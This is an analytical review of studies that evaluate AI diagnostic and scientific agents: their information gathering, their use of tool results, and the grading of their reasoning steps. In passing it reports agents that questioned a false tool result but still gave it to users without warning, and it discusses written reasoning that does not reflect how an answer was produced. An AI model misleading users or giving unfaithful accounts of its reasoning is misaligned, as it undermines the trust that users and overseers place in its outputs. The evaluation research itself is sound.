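One patient was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered expensive tests including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. Nori and colleagues' system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors. The panel considered what poisons a patient could find in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols supported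 the diagnosis. The total cost was $795, including at least $300 for the visit, so the tests cost at most $495.

The table shows averages over many cases. The last column divides the average cost by the accuracy.

| Solver | Accuracy | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 | $5,600 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
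| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 82% | $4,735 | $5,800 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 80% | $2,396 | $3,000 |

The comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage. All 21 were generalists, and they couldn't search the internet or consult a specialist, as they might with a real patient. They also worked only on the 56 most recent cases, whereas the table's figures for models cover all 304.

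Among models working without the panel, the more accurate ones tended to spend more. Nori and colleagues call the weaker models' savings a "false economy", because these models considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the others. But not all of o3's spending was useful, because it tended to order tests that were reasonable for the diseases it was considering rather than those that would best distinguish between them. With the panel, o3 was at least as accurate and spent 40% less.

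Ordering tests one at a time instead of in batches of up to three also cut the average cost on the 56 recent cases from $5,084 to $3,991, and the panel was right 84% of the time either way. The saving makes sense because each result can show that the next test is unnecessary.

### The same models with and without the full case

Chiu and colleagues tested how much worse models do when they have to ask for information. In their exam, a model questions and examines the patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, then orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. Once it starts ordering tests, it can't go back to questioning the patient. They compared six models on 934 cases and also gave each model the full cases from the start.

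| Model | Turns per case | Correct after asking | Correct with the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.8 | 35% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 8.9 | 32% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5 | 23% | 61% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 8.5 | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 | 5.5 | 21% | 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 7.0 | 16% | 60% |

Every model was at least roughly twice as accurate when it was given the full case. But part of this gap comes from the scoring. When a model had to ask for information, it got credit for a correct diagnosis only if it had also ordered at least one relevant test, a condition that didn't apply when it was given the full case. A model that recognised the disease from the patient's history and ordered no relevant test would score zero, even though an expert might sometimes make the diagnosis the same way. Having to ask therefore probably lowers accuracy by less than the gap in the table.

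The number of turns a model takes doesn't predict its accuracy well. Llama-4 Maverick took almost as many turns as Gemini but was right much less often, and DeepSeek-R1 was right as often as Llama in three fewer turns.

The models' precision was generally higher than their recall, so they asked fairly selective questions but missed relevant facts. Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause. It attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to premature closure, 90 to inadequate tests and 9 to errors in diagnostic codes.

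In one example of premature closure, a 28-year-old man had severe pain in his upper abdomen. The model gave pancreatitis a 70% chance and a peptic ulcer 20%. It wrote that the patient needed blood tests and an ultrasound, but ordered only the blood tests. When these pointed to pancreatitis, it made that its final diagnosis, with 100% confidence. The patient did have pancreatitis, but an ulcer had caused it. The blood tests were sensible, so a precision score would probably not have revealed the problem.

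### OncoRounds

OncoRounds, published in July 2026, tests many more models. Braitsch and colleagues gave 32 of them 20 complex blood-cancer cases, which a specialist had written from scratch so that the models couldn't have seen them before. Each case has three rounds, which move from a clinic to a hospital ward to a final work-up that includes genetic tests. The model can request one item per turn. At the end of each round, it gives a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini grade these by majority vote, with partial credit.

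The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 40%. Models averaged 67% for diagnosis, 59% for treatment and 44% for alternative diagnoses. Stronger models have come out since.

| Average | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Overall score | 58% | 55% | 51% |

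Requests fell by almost half between the first two rounds, but the models still obtained the same share of the available data. A tester who only counted requests would have wrongly concluded that the models had become less thorough. Thoroughness did decline in the last round, when several models asked for only one or two items and left genetic results unread.

The fall in the overall score is harder to interpret, because each round required a more specific diagnosis. "Acute leukemia" could earn full credit in the first round but not in the last. Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17% in the first round to 12% in the last, while partly correct ones rose from 34% to 47%.

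Models that obtained more of the available data scored higher overall (correlation R = 0.69). Differences in the share of data obtained statistically account for about half of the variation in scores between models (R² = 0.48).

But this share doesn't measure good judgement, because it counts all the available data, relevant or not, and a model that asked for everything would get 100%. The average number of requests per round, which Braitsch and colleagues list for each model, correlates with the overall score almost as strongly as the share does, at about 0.64.

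There are also clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 65%, though Sonnet made 4.3 requests per round and Opus made 7.6. GLM 4.7, a Chinese open model, made 5.6 requests per round and scored only 50%.

### High marks for reasoning

Braitsch and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 1,008 reasoning traces from the 17 models that provided them in full. The rubric, developed for assessing trainee doctors' notes, gives up to ten points for summarising the case, listing possible diagnoses, explaining the leading one and considering alternatives. A score of six or more counts as high-quality reasoning, and 91% of the traces reached it.

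The paper's abstract says these scores "decorrelated from accuracy", but the main text reports a correlation of R = 0.56 between models' average rubric scores and their overall scores. The averages in the paper's tables give about 0.55, so the main text seems to be right.

The abstract makes more sense if it refers to the pass rate. Since 91% of traces pass but the models' overall scores average 56%, a pass is weak evidence that the answer is right. The pass rate can still rank the models, though, which is what the correlation measures.

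Even the ranking depends heavily on a few weak models. Without the three lowest-scoring of the 17 models, the correlation falls to about 0.17. Removing the extremes usually weakens a correlation, and 14 models aren't many, so this is only suggestive. Still, the rubric seems to identify weak models better than it ranks the others.

The results by round fit the abstract better. In the last round, most models' rubric scores rose slightly even though they requested much less of the available data and scored lower overall. This is probably because the rubric gives no points for requesting data. A model can summarize the data it has well and weigh several diagnoses without ordering the test that would decide between them.

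The researchers' count of reasoning errors has the same limitation. Claude judged each error by what the model knew at the time, and the list of error types left out incomplete work-ups. Claude found errors in only 9% of the traces. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that stopping the search too early was one of the dominant failures, but their breakdown of error types is based on just 93 errors. The low share of data requested in the last round is better evidence for that conclusion.

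These correlations all compare one model with another. They don't show whether a given model's high-scoring traces are more likely to lead to the right diagnosis, which a tester would need to know to judge individual solutions.

### Could general ability explain the correlations?

A more capable model might both ask for more data and make better diagnoses, without the first causing the second. If general ability correlated at 0.83 with each, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69 between them. For the rubric, a correlation of 0.75 with each would be enough to produce 0.56.

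General ability clearly matters to some extent. Newer models did better in OncoRounds (R = 0.51), as did larger ones among the 15 whose size is public (R = 0.45). Braitsch and colleagues didn't adjust for release date or size. They also report no run in which the models received all the data, so their conclusion that medical knowledge isn't the main limitation goes further than their evidence.

Comparing a model with itself avoids much of this problem. The oral-exam study gave the same models the full cases, and MAI-DxO changed how o3 chose its tests. Both suggest that what a model asks for matters, regardless of its general ability.

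None of these studies compares different ways of reaching a *correct* answer, which is the comparison a process signature depends on. The closest is probably the earlier result that attending physicians were about as accurate as residents but needed fewer findings.

### Pumps, wiring and machines

Marozzo and Liò tested models on diagnosing technical faults instead of diseases. They took 100 solved electrical, hydraulic and mechanical problems from online forums. A simulated user answered the model's questions using only what people had written before anyone posted the solution. The main tests used Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is newer than the models in OncoRounds. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how close the diagnosis was to the reported fault.

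| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without questions | 0 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning with questions when the model wants them | 3.7 | 72.8 |
| Up to five questions | 5.0 | 72.3 |
| Tree of Thoughts (explores many lines of reasoning) | 2.5 | 61.5 |
| Marozzo and Liò's agent | 5.2 | 79.2 |

The model scored about five points higher when it could ask questions, though with 100 cases that difference could be chance. Asking five questions instead of an average of 3.7 didn't help. Tree of Thoughts considered 21 possible faults per case, far more than any other method, but scored lowest, so a long list of hypotheses is not much use by itself.

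Marozzo and Liò's agent asked almost the same number of questions as the five-question method but scored seven points higher. It makes two separate diagnoses and, if they differ, asks a question whose answer should depend on which is right. For the pump, it might ask whether the motor hums. The idea is similar to information gain, though the agent doesn't calculate it.

Better questions only partly explain the agent's performance. The agent scored 75.0 without its follow-up questions and 76.0 without its final comparison of the competing diagnoses. The full agent's lead over a model free to ask questions at any point was similar with two other models, at 6.2 points with GPT-5.6 Terra and 7.7 with Claude Sonnet 5.

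### When few requests are a good sign

Whether a short list of requests shows expertise or premature closure depends on what was still uncertain when the solver stopped. Suppose the pump's capacitor has worn out, and two solvers each ask two questions:

| | First answer | Second answer | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | The motor hums | The rotor turns freely | Capacitor |
| Solver B | The breaker hasn't tripped | The rotor turns freely | Capacitor or pressure switch |

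Both solvers say it's the capacitor. Solver A worked it out, whereas Solver B guessed, with a 50% chance of being wrong. If all of these questions are on the experts' list, the two solvers also have the same precision and recall. Only the remaining uncertainty distinguishes them, at 0 bits for A and 1 bit for B.

A tester can use independent probabilities to calculate how much uncertainty is left when a model stops asking for information, then check whether any request still available would have reduced it. If one would have, the model may have stopped too early, even if its answer was right. Otherwise, asking for little was efficient.

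A model can reasonably stop asking for information while some uncertainty remains. If two possible diseases have the same treatment, paying for a test to distinguish them may be a waste. If one of them is dangerous and needs different treatment, even a small chance of it can justify another test. The tester therefore also needs to know how much harm each mistake would do.

A model might also ask for little because it remembers the published case. Nori and colleagues checked for this using the 56 recent cases, most of which came out after the models' training data ended, and found that their system did about as well on them. Chiu and colleagues gave models the title and first sentence of each case report, asked for the second sentence, and found no exact copies among the closest matches.

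The simplest check is to show an expert the items that the model didn't request and ask whether any of them would change the diagnosis. Models would often fail this check in the last round of OncoRounds, because the full diagnosis usually depended on details, such as genetic results, that many of them hadn't requested. The panel in the hand-sanitiser case would probably pass, because although it spent little, it asked about the most likely poison and then ordered a test to confirm it.

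## What an agent does with the results of its tool calls

A solver can request exactly the right test and then make no use of the result. To detect this, a tester needs the whole trajectory, the sequence of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and returned results, and a way to mark which steps draw on which. (An agent here is a language model running in a loop, in which it calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next.)

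The most ambitious attempt so far comes from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents on scientific tasks more than 25,000 times, turned a sample of the runs into graphs, and concluded that agents routinely ignore the evidence they gather. This conclusion has some merit, but the headline numbers depend heavily on how the graphs are drawn.

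### Drawing a trajectory as a graph

Each node in the graph is a step in the trajectory.

| Node | What it is |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A claim that the agent could later revise |
| Test | An action that seeks information, such as a measurement or a lookup |
| Evidence | Whatever a tool returns |
| Judgement | An interpretation that goes beyond repeating the evidence |
| Commitment | Settling on an answer that the evidence doesn't yet fully support |

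Edges connect a hypothesis to a test of it, a test to its result, and a result to any judgement or hypothesis it informs or contradicts. The paper's main text also lists updates as nodes, but in the detailed instructions an update is an edge from one hypothesis to the revised one that replaces it.

In one task, the agent has to work out a hidden network of resistors by measuring the resistance between pairs of points. In a small invented version, the circuit has three terminals, A, B and C, and no other junctions. The hidden network is a triangle of three 30 Ω resistors. Any two terminals are connected by two parallel paths, one of 30 Ω and one of 60 Ω, so every measurement gives 30 × 60 ÷ 90 = 20 Ω.

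| Expert-like run | Rote run |
|---|---|
| **Test, evidence:** A to B is 20 Ω. | **Test, evidence:** A to B is 20 Ω. |
| **Test, evidence:** B to C is 20 Ω. | **Test, evidence:** B to C is 20 Ω. |
| **Hypothesis:** Two 20 Ω resistors in a chain. A to C should then be 40 Ω. | **Hypothesis:** Two 20 Ω resistors in a chain. |
| **Test, evidence:** A to C is 20 Ω. | **Test, evidence:** A to C is 20 Ω. |
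| **Judgement:** That rules out a chain. There must be another path from A to C. | **Commitment:** The circuit is two 20 Ω resistors in a chain. |
| **Updated hypothesis:** A triangle of 30 Ω resistors. | |
| **Test, evidence:** The checking tool accepts the triangle. | |

In the expert-like run, an edge runs from the third measurement to a judgement that contradicts the chain and leads to the triangle. In the rote run, no edge leaves the third measurement, so it counts as ignored.

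A rote solver could also use every result and still be wrong. If it took each reading as the value of the resistor between those two terminals, it would answer with a triangle of 20 Ω resistors, but such a triangle would give readings of 13.3 Ω, not 20 Ω. All three readings would still have edges to that answer, because an edge shows only that the agent used a result, not that it used it sensibly.

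### More than 25,000 runs

The tasks came from eight domains. In four, including molecular simulation and running an atomic force microscope, the agent mainly had to carry out a workflow. In a fifth, it had to plan how to synthesise a molecule. The other three required forming and testing hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, identifying the ions in a solution, and working out hidden circuits.

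Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They ran each model in two scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that prompts a model, carries out its tool calls and feeds back the results. One scaffold, ReAct, has the model write its reasoning before each action. The other passes tool calls in a structured format and doesn't require an explanation.

Claude generally did best. With ReAct, it built every molecule-on-surface model correctly, but it identified the ions in only 60% of the easiest solutions and 28% of the hardest. GPT-4o with the same scaffold identified them in 6% of the easiest and none of the hardest.

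The graphs come from a much smaller sample of about 620 trajectories, all from ReAct. A model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the nodes and then the edges. A program then searched the graphs for predefined patterns.

| Pattern | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a hypothesis | 71% |
| At least one result goes unused | 68% |
| At least one hypothesis goes untested | 53% |
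| Contrary evidence leads to a revised hypothesis | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

In one example, Claude proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had one from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway.

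### The model, the scaffold and a head start

Ríos-García and colleagues also measured each model's knowledge and reasoning ability with separate multiple-choice questions, then used these and other factors to predict agents' success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5%, and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions for 0.1%.

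The 41.4% is the base model's share of performance only, because the calculation predicts only success, although the abstract presents it as a share of behaviour too. The scaffold's share is tiny partly because the two scaffolds chosen were both simple. MAI-DxO, the simulated panel of doctors, is far more elaborate, and with a budget it cut o3's average cost per case by about 70%. Even the two simple scaffolds sometimes produced very different results. GPT-OSS scored 0% on the surface-building task with ReAct and 100% with structured tool calls, perhaps because it often produced badly formatted responses.

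In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues took steps from earlier runs, re-ran the tool calls in them, and let a new run continue from there. Some agents received the first one or two steps, and others received all but the last one or two.

In a workflow task, where the agent built a machine-learning model to predict material properties, giving it one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate. On the spectra, ion and synthesis-planning tasks, success rose only when the agent received nearly the whole run. Late steps from a failed run reduced success to 12% or less on the spectra and ion tasks, but success stayed at 40% or more on the machine-learning task.

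So a wrong start is hard to escape when the task depends on testing hypotheses. The abstract goes further, saying that the reasoning patterns themselves persist even with a nearly complete successful run. The experiment doesn't directly support this, because it measured success rates, which improved in that condition.

### What counts as ignoring evidence

The 68% is the share of runs in which agents left at least one result unused, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* correctly reports, so agents may have used most of what they found. An agent writes about 15 messages per run in the hidden-circuit task, most of them with a tool call, and about 39 in the ion task. If each result had the same independent 7% chance of going unused, an agent would use 93% of its results on average but leave at least one of 15 unused in 66% of runs. The measure therefore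 penalises agents that gather more evidence.

This may help explain an odd result. Claude, the best model, left a result unused in 81% of trajectories, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and only 35% for GPT-OSS. Claude tended to make the most tool calls. GPT-OSS looks most careful with evidence, but its graphs come entirely from ReAct, the scaffold in which it scored close to zero on most tasks. (The text of the paper's appendix gives 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o. The lower figures, from its table, fit the overall 68% better.)

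A bigger problem is that the rules for drawing edges allow an edge from evidence to a judgement, a hypothesis or a commitment, but not to the next test. Suppose an agent looks up which reagents are available and immediately adds one of them to the solution. The agent has used the list, but the list counts as ignored unless the agent also writes a comment about it. An expert following a familiar routine also acts on each result without commenting on it.

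That probably accounts for some of the difference between domains. Agents left a result unused in 82% of trajectories in workflow tasks, compared with 60% in hypothesis-driven ones. Yet the leading agents scored nearly perfectly on the more guided workflow tasks. An unused result is often harmless when a known procedure is enough. But almost every agent scored zero on the two hardest microscope tasks, which were also workflow tasks. Ríos-García and colleagues don't compare the graphs of successful and failed runs, so their figures can't give a likelihood ratio for any pattern.

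A hypothesis that never changes isn't necessarily a fault, since a solver whose first idea is right has no reason to revise it. An agent may also revise its hypothesis without recording the change. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent built around planning spent 83% of its steps on tests and recorded no updates to its beliefs. A protocol that required a record of each change produced updates tied to particular evidence. But an agent can fill in such a record without using good judgement, as students can with a problem-solving template.

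The grader's labels are also less reliable than their agreement with expert judgment suggests. Three experts reviewed 25 trajectories and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they seem to have checked only the nodes and edges that the grader had drawn, whereas a result counts as ignored because of missing edges. Its instructions were to leave out an edge if it was uncertain. It also read only 20 messages at a time, so it could easily miss an agent's use of a result much later.

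The paper's example of ignored evidence is debatable, because Claude did use the evidence, but badly. Claude asked for molecules with a given chemical formula and received a list of 20 candidates, including the right one. According to the paper, it never consulted the list. But in its next messages, Claude mentioned the list twice and said it would focus on the candidates with methyl ester groups. It then tested a methyl ester with 16 carbon atoms, although the formula had 18.

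None of these figures has a human baseline. Ríos-García and colleagues write that agents fail to adapt their reasoning to the task "as a human practitioner would", but they drew no graphs of people's work. Experts don't use everything they find out either. The physics professor R.E., for example, did a calculation that wasn't needed. Having a few chemists think aloud while doing the ion task would show how much of the 68% is peculiar to models.

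### Where the evidence gets lost

The three models are also old now. Later studies of other models, using different methods, mostly support the broad finding that agents often go wrong even when they have the evidence they need.

A follow-up, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, November 2026), made it possible to see where the reasoning fails. The researchers built artificial organisms with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Agents could run up to 31 experiments before they had to name the fault and then propose a treatment. Since the researchers knew how each organism worked, they could calculate which experiments would distinguish the true fault from the alternatives.

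Claude Opus 4.6 successfully treated all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. A treatment can work by compensating for the fault elsewhere in the network. A tester who graded only the treatments would therefore have given the agent a perfect score on these organisms, even though it often failed to identify the fault.

Across seven models, in sessions where an experiment could distinguish the correct diagnosis from at least one alternative, agents ran such an experiment 91% of the time. They made the correct diagnosis in only 30% of the sessions where they did. They ran a median of 16 more experiments after first seeing the evidence, so they hadn't found it too late.

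Gogleva and colleagues then gave models the records of 43 sessions and varied how much help came with them:

| The model receives | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The record, two possible faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| The record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The record only | 37–77% |

Models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it if someone told them what each explanation predicted. They had much more trouble working out the predictions themselves, which requires a model of the situation that a plug-and-chug solver doesn't build. In the circuit example, a solver needs to know that a chain should give 40 Ω in order to interpret the 20 Ω result.

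The organisms are limited as evidence about real science. They are unfamiliar by design, and human biologists might also struggle to predict how a network of 20 unknown genes responds, though Gogleva and colleagues didn't test any biologists.

Other studies find evidence lost at different points. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 68 failed runs in which evidence against the agent's mistake appeared before the failure became visible. Agents acted on the evidence in seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. Because all these runs failed, they don't show how often successful agents also disregard such evidence. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) checks whether an agent that answered wrongly never computed the right value, computed it but never saw it, or saw it but gave a different answer. One way of presenting a chemistry simulator's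 long reports made agents less likely to answer with the right value, though they computed it about as often. When an agent seems to ignore evidence, the way the tool displays its results may therefore sometimes be the cause.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, point out that two agents could produce identical trajectories on one set of data but respond differently if the data changed. No graph or grader based only on the original trajectory can tell the two agents apart. In Zhang and Li's tests of newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude agents correctly answered 95% of questions about cell data, and 83% when given no data. An agent that already knows the answer can run the right analysis and describe it well without depending on it.

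### Reference paths and repeated calls

Most scores for tool use don't need a graph. A common approach compares the agent's calls with a reference path, a sequence known to solve the task. *RS-Claw* (2026), which tests agents on satellite and aerial images, defines several such scores:

- **Any order:** the share of reference tools that the agent used at all.
- **In order:** the share it used in the reference order, with other calls allowed in between.
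- **Exact match:** the share of positions at which the two sequences agree, up to the end of the shorter one.
- **Efficiency:** the agent's number of calls divided by the reference number.

*TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) also checks the values the agent passes to each tool. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) adds a score for how far the agent follows the reference before departing from it.

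A redundancy score measures wasted calls instead. In *FinTrace* (2026), a test on financial tasks, the score is 1 minus the share of calls that exactly repeat an earlier one. *LAMMI-Pathology* (2026) also counts near-repeats, in which the agent calls the same tool with very similar inputs.

The circuit shows how these scores can go wrong. Suppose the reference path is to measure A–B, B–C and A–C, then use the checking tool. In the table, each measurement counts as a separate tool. The table also adds a third run, in which the agent measures B–C first, measures A–C twice and gets the right answer.

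| Run | Answer | Any order | In order | Exact match | Efficiency | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-like | Right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Rote | Wrong | 75% | 75% | 100% | 0.75 | 100% |
| Reordered, with a repeat | Right | 100% | 75% | 25% | 1.25 | 80% |

Stopping before the last step gives the rote run a perfect exact match and also makes it look the most efficient. The third run loses marks for swapping two measurements whose order doesn't matter.

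A reference path can also be longer than necessary, so *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) sensibly accepts any correct answer reached by a shorter route and uses comparison with the reference only as a secondary check.

Redundancy scores measure a real weakness. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), models recognised useless search results 97–100% of the time but kept searching. After judging five results in a row useless, the small model Qwen3-8B stopped searching and answered on only one of 292 questions. But a repeated call mostly shows that an agent is stuck or careless. A plug-and-chug solver may need very few calls, so a low redundancy score doesn't rule out plug-and-chug.

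### Telling plug-and-chug from an efficient routine

An expert with a good routine and a plug-and-chug solver can both follow the standard path without repeating themselves or commenting on each result. If both also get the right answer, reference-path and redundancy scores can't distinguish them. In one example from *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Qwen-72B both answered correctly, and Qwen took the shortest route. On another problem both failed, but GPT-4.1 searched for the missing information while Qwen made it up. Qwen's short route on the first problem therefore didn't show that it would notice missing information.

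A sophisticated pattern of tests doesn't solve the problem either. In the artificial organisms, agents that pushed the faulty gene's activity both up and down diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that changed it in only one direction. But Gogleva and colleagues also ran a simple script that blocks and boosts every gene in turn, and it scored only 10% on diagnosis. Opus 4.6, the best at diagnosis, tested a smaller share of its targets in both directions than any other model. Testing the faulty gene in both directions probably reflects good suspicions about which gene to test, and a tester can't check for it without knowing the true fault.

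Scripts like this one are useful because we know they follow a rote method. *DataTrace* (2026), which asks agents to find the causes of data errors, runs several such scripts on every task, including one that blames the place where the symptom appears. If a script gets the right answer and shows the same pattern as the agent, the pattern isn't evidence of understanding.

The most promising results to examine are those that conflict with what the agent expected. If the hidden circuit had been a chain, the last reading would have been 40 Ω, and both the expert-like run and the rote run would have ended with the right answer. Only the unexpected reading of 20 Ω distinguished them. A tester could therefore count how often an unexpected result changes what the agent does next. The graphs already provide a similar measure, which shows that Claude and GPT-4o each left a contradiction unresolved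 in just under a quarter of trajectories. That rate is more worrying than the 68% figure, even though it is lower.

To get enough unexpected results, a tester can create them. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), researchers made one decisive record unavailable. Agents then took the action that depended on it much less often, but still did so in about half of the runs.

Changing course isn't always right, though, because the tool may be wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tests agents with altered search results, code output and answers from other models. Some agents questioned a false result and even mentioned the correct value, but then gave the user the false one without a warning. An expert who got 20 Ω instead of 40 Ω might well measure A–C again before abandoning the chain, but a redundancy score would count the second measurement as a wasted call.

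## Whether written reasoning is sound and whether it produced the answer

Most process measures rely on what a model writes, and testers often merge two questions about that writing. Step validity is whether each written step follows from what comes before it. Faithfulness is whether the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues argue for judging them separately. In the braking car problem, for example, a model that remembered the answer, 48 m, could write a flawless derivation afterwards, which would be valid but unfaithful. If a model misread the deceleration as 5 m/s² and wrote out the calculation it used, its reasoning would be faithful but invalid.

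### Grading the steps

To grade step validity, a person or a model reads a solution in order and marks the first false step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) graded 237 physics solutions this way. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions in numbered steps to 79 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering many disciplines. A wrong equation counted as an error, and so did a false claim about an approach that the model later dropped. Trying an approach and dropping it was not an error in itself, and neither was leaving out the justification for a plausible claim.

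Under these rules, a plug-and-chug solution to the 4-second braking problem contains no errors. The formula applies, and the substitution and arithmetic are right. The solver never checked whether the car stops before the 4 seconds are up, but omitting that check doesn't count as an error. Step grading can therefore expose a bad argument, but it can't show that a solver who gave a good argument built a model of the situation.

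Experts often disagree about where an argument goes wrong. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. In the main study, physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated the errors in all of them. When both sides named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51% of the time. The lead author settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label.

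Developers also train models, called process reward models, to score steps automatically. Some learn from steps that people have labelled. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) explains that others learn from how often a model reaches the right answer when it finishes the solution several times from each step. This measures how promising a step is, not whether it's true. For example, "this formula always holds for a braking car" is false, but it would get a high score on the 4-second question because it would nearly always lead to the right answer.

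### How often a right answer hides a bad argument

Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained an error. Eight of the errors were in an approach the model abandoned or a step it later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that didn't affect the answer. Only two of the 154 solutions (about 1%) lacked a valid argument for their answer.

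One of these two questions asked how many of a certain set of values lay below 14. The model wrongly assumed that the values above zero came in identical pairs. The two that mattered were actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right. The other question asked whether adding a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a particular frequency. The model argued that an amplitude would fall and answered "down". The frequency does fall, but for a different reason.

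This suggests that models rarely reach correct answers to hard questions by outright luck, though 1% is a rough figure. The people and models that labeled the solutions could see the correct answers, which may have made them more likely to miss subtle errors in correct solutions. The questions also required exact answers, which makes lucky guesses rare. Missing justifications didn't count as errors, so the 130 correct solutions without errors could include plug-and-chug, and the 1% doesn't measure how common that is.

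### Graders that check the answer instead

Yeadon and colleagues also tested eight models as graders, from the fairly small Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions a grader flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The graders averaged 64% without seeing the correct answer and 80% with it.

Much of that improvement came from comparing answers. A rule that flags a solution only when its final answer is wrong would score 89% on the same data, but would miss all 24 flawed solutions with right answers. The table shows how often graders reported an error when given different information.

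| Solution | What the graders received | Change in reported errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The correct answer instead of none | +30 points |
| Right answer, error in the reasoning | The correct answer instead of none | −8 points |
| Wrong answer | A false key that matches it instead of the correct answer | −66 points |
| Right answer, sound reasoning | A false key that conflicts with it instead of the correct answer | +58 points |

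The 8-point drop could be chance, but the effects of the false keys are very large. When a false key conflicted with a sound solution, the graders blamed a step in the middle of the argument in 83% of the newly flagged cases, rather than just reporting a mismatch. False keys also misled strong graders. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when it had no key, but only 19% when a false key matched the wrong answer.

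Trusting the key wasn't unreasonable, since the prompt described it as correct. But real keys are sometimes wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the exam and found problems with the official answers to 16.

A tester looking for process signatures mostly needs to compare solutions that reach the right answer. On these solutions alone, the graders' balanced accuracy was 59% without the key and 60% with it, so on average they were only a little better than guessing. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise found no consistent benefit from giving four smaller models the correct answer. On PRMBench, which tests whether models can find faulty steps, these models identified the first wrong step 58–67% of the time, whether or not they were given the answer.

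Hiding the answer key may not be enough, because a capable grader can work out the answer itself. For *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to math problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a premise from the question, or substituted a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, using instructions and examples that explained why such flaws should lose marks.

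All nine models could solve at least 94% of the original problems. But OpenAI's o1, from 2024, marked down only 25% of the damaged solutions. GPT-5 marked down 52%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, marked down 83%. The graders often solved the problem themselves and then confirmed that the answers matched. Process reward models failed in similar ways, even though they are trained to judge steps.

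Sun and colleagues gave similar tasks to 195 people, who solved 81% of the problems and caught 75% of the damaged solutions. But the people worked only on grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them, so the real difference between people and models is probably smaller than it appears from these figures.

Some of the graders' mistakes are also debatable. People were close to chance at noticing a deleted step, and a reasonable teacher might accept a solution that skips one. In another problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution invokes a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with the equation t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues object that the student never wrote it. But the solution describes 20 as the number that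 completes the set of 60 when doubled to represent the cars, which is much the same equation in words.

Sun and colleagues also added one to the final answer in some damaged solutions. Four open models that had accepted these solutions then rejected 51–87% of them. This is weak evidence of bias, because a wrong answer is itself a flaw. The false keys are better evidence because they left the solution unchanged.

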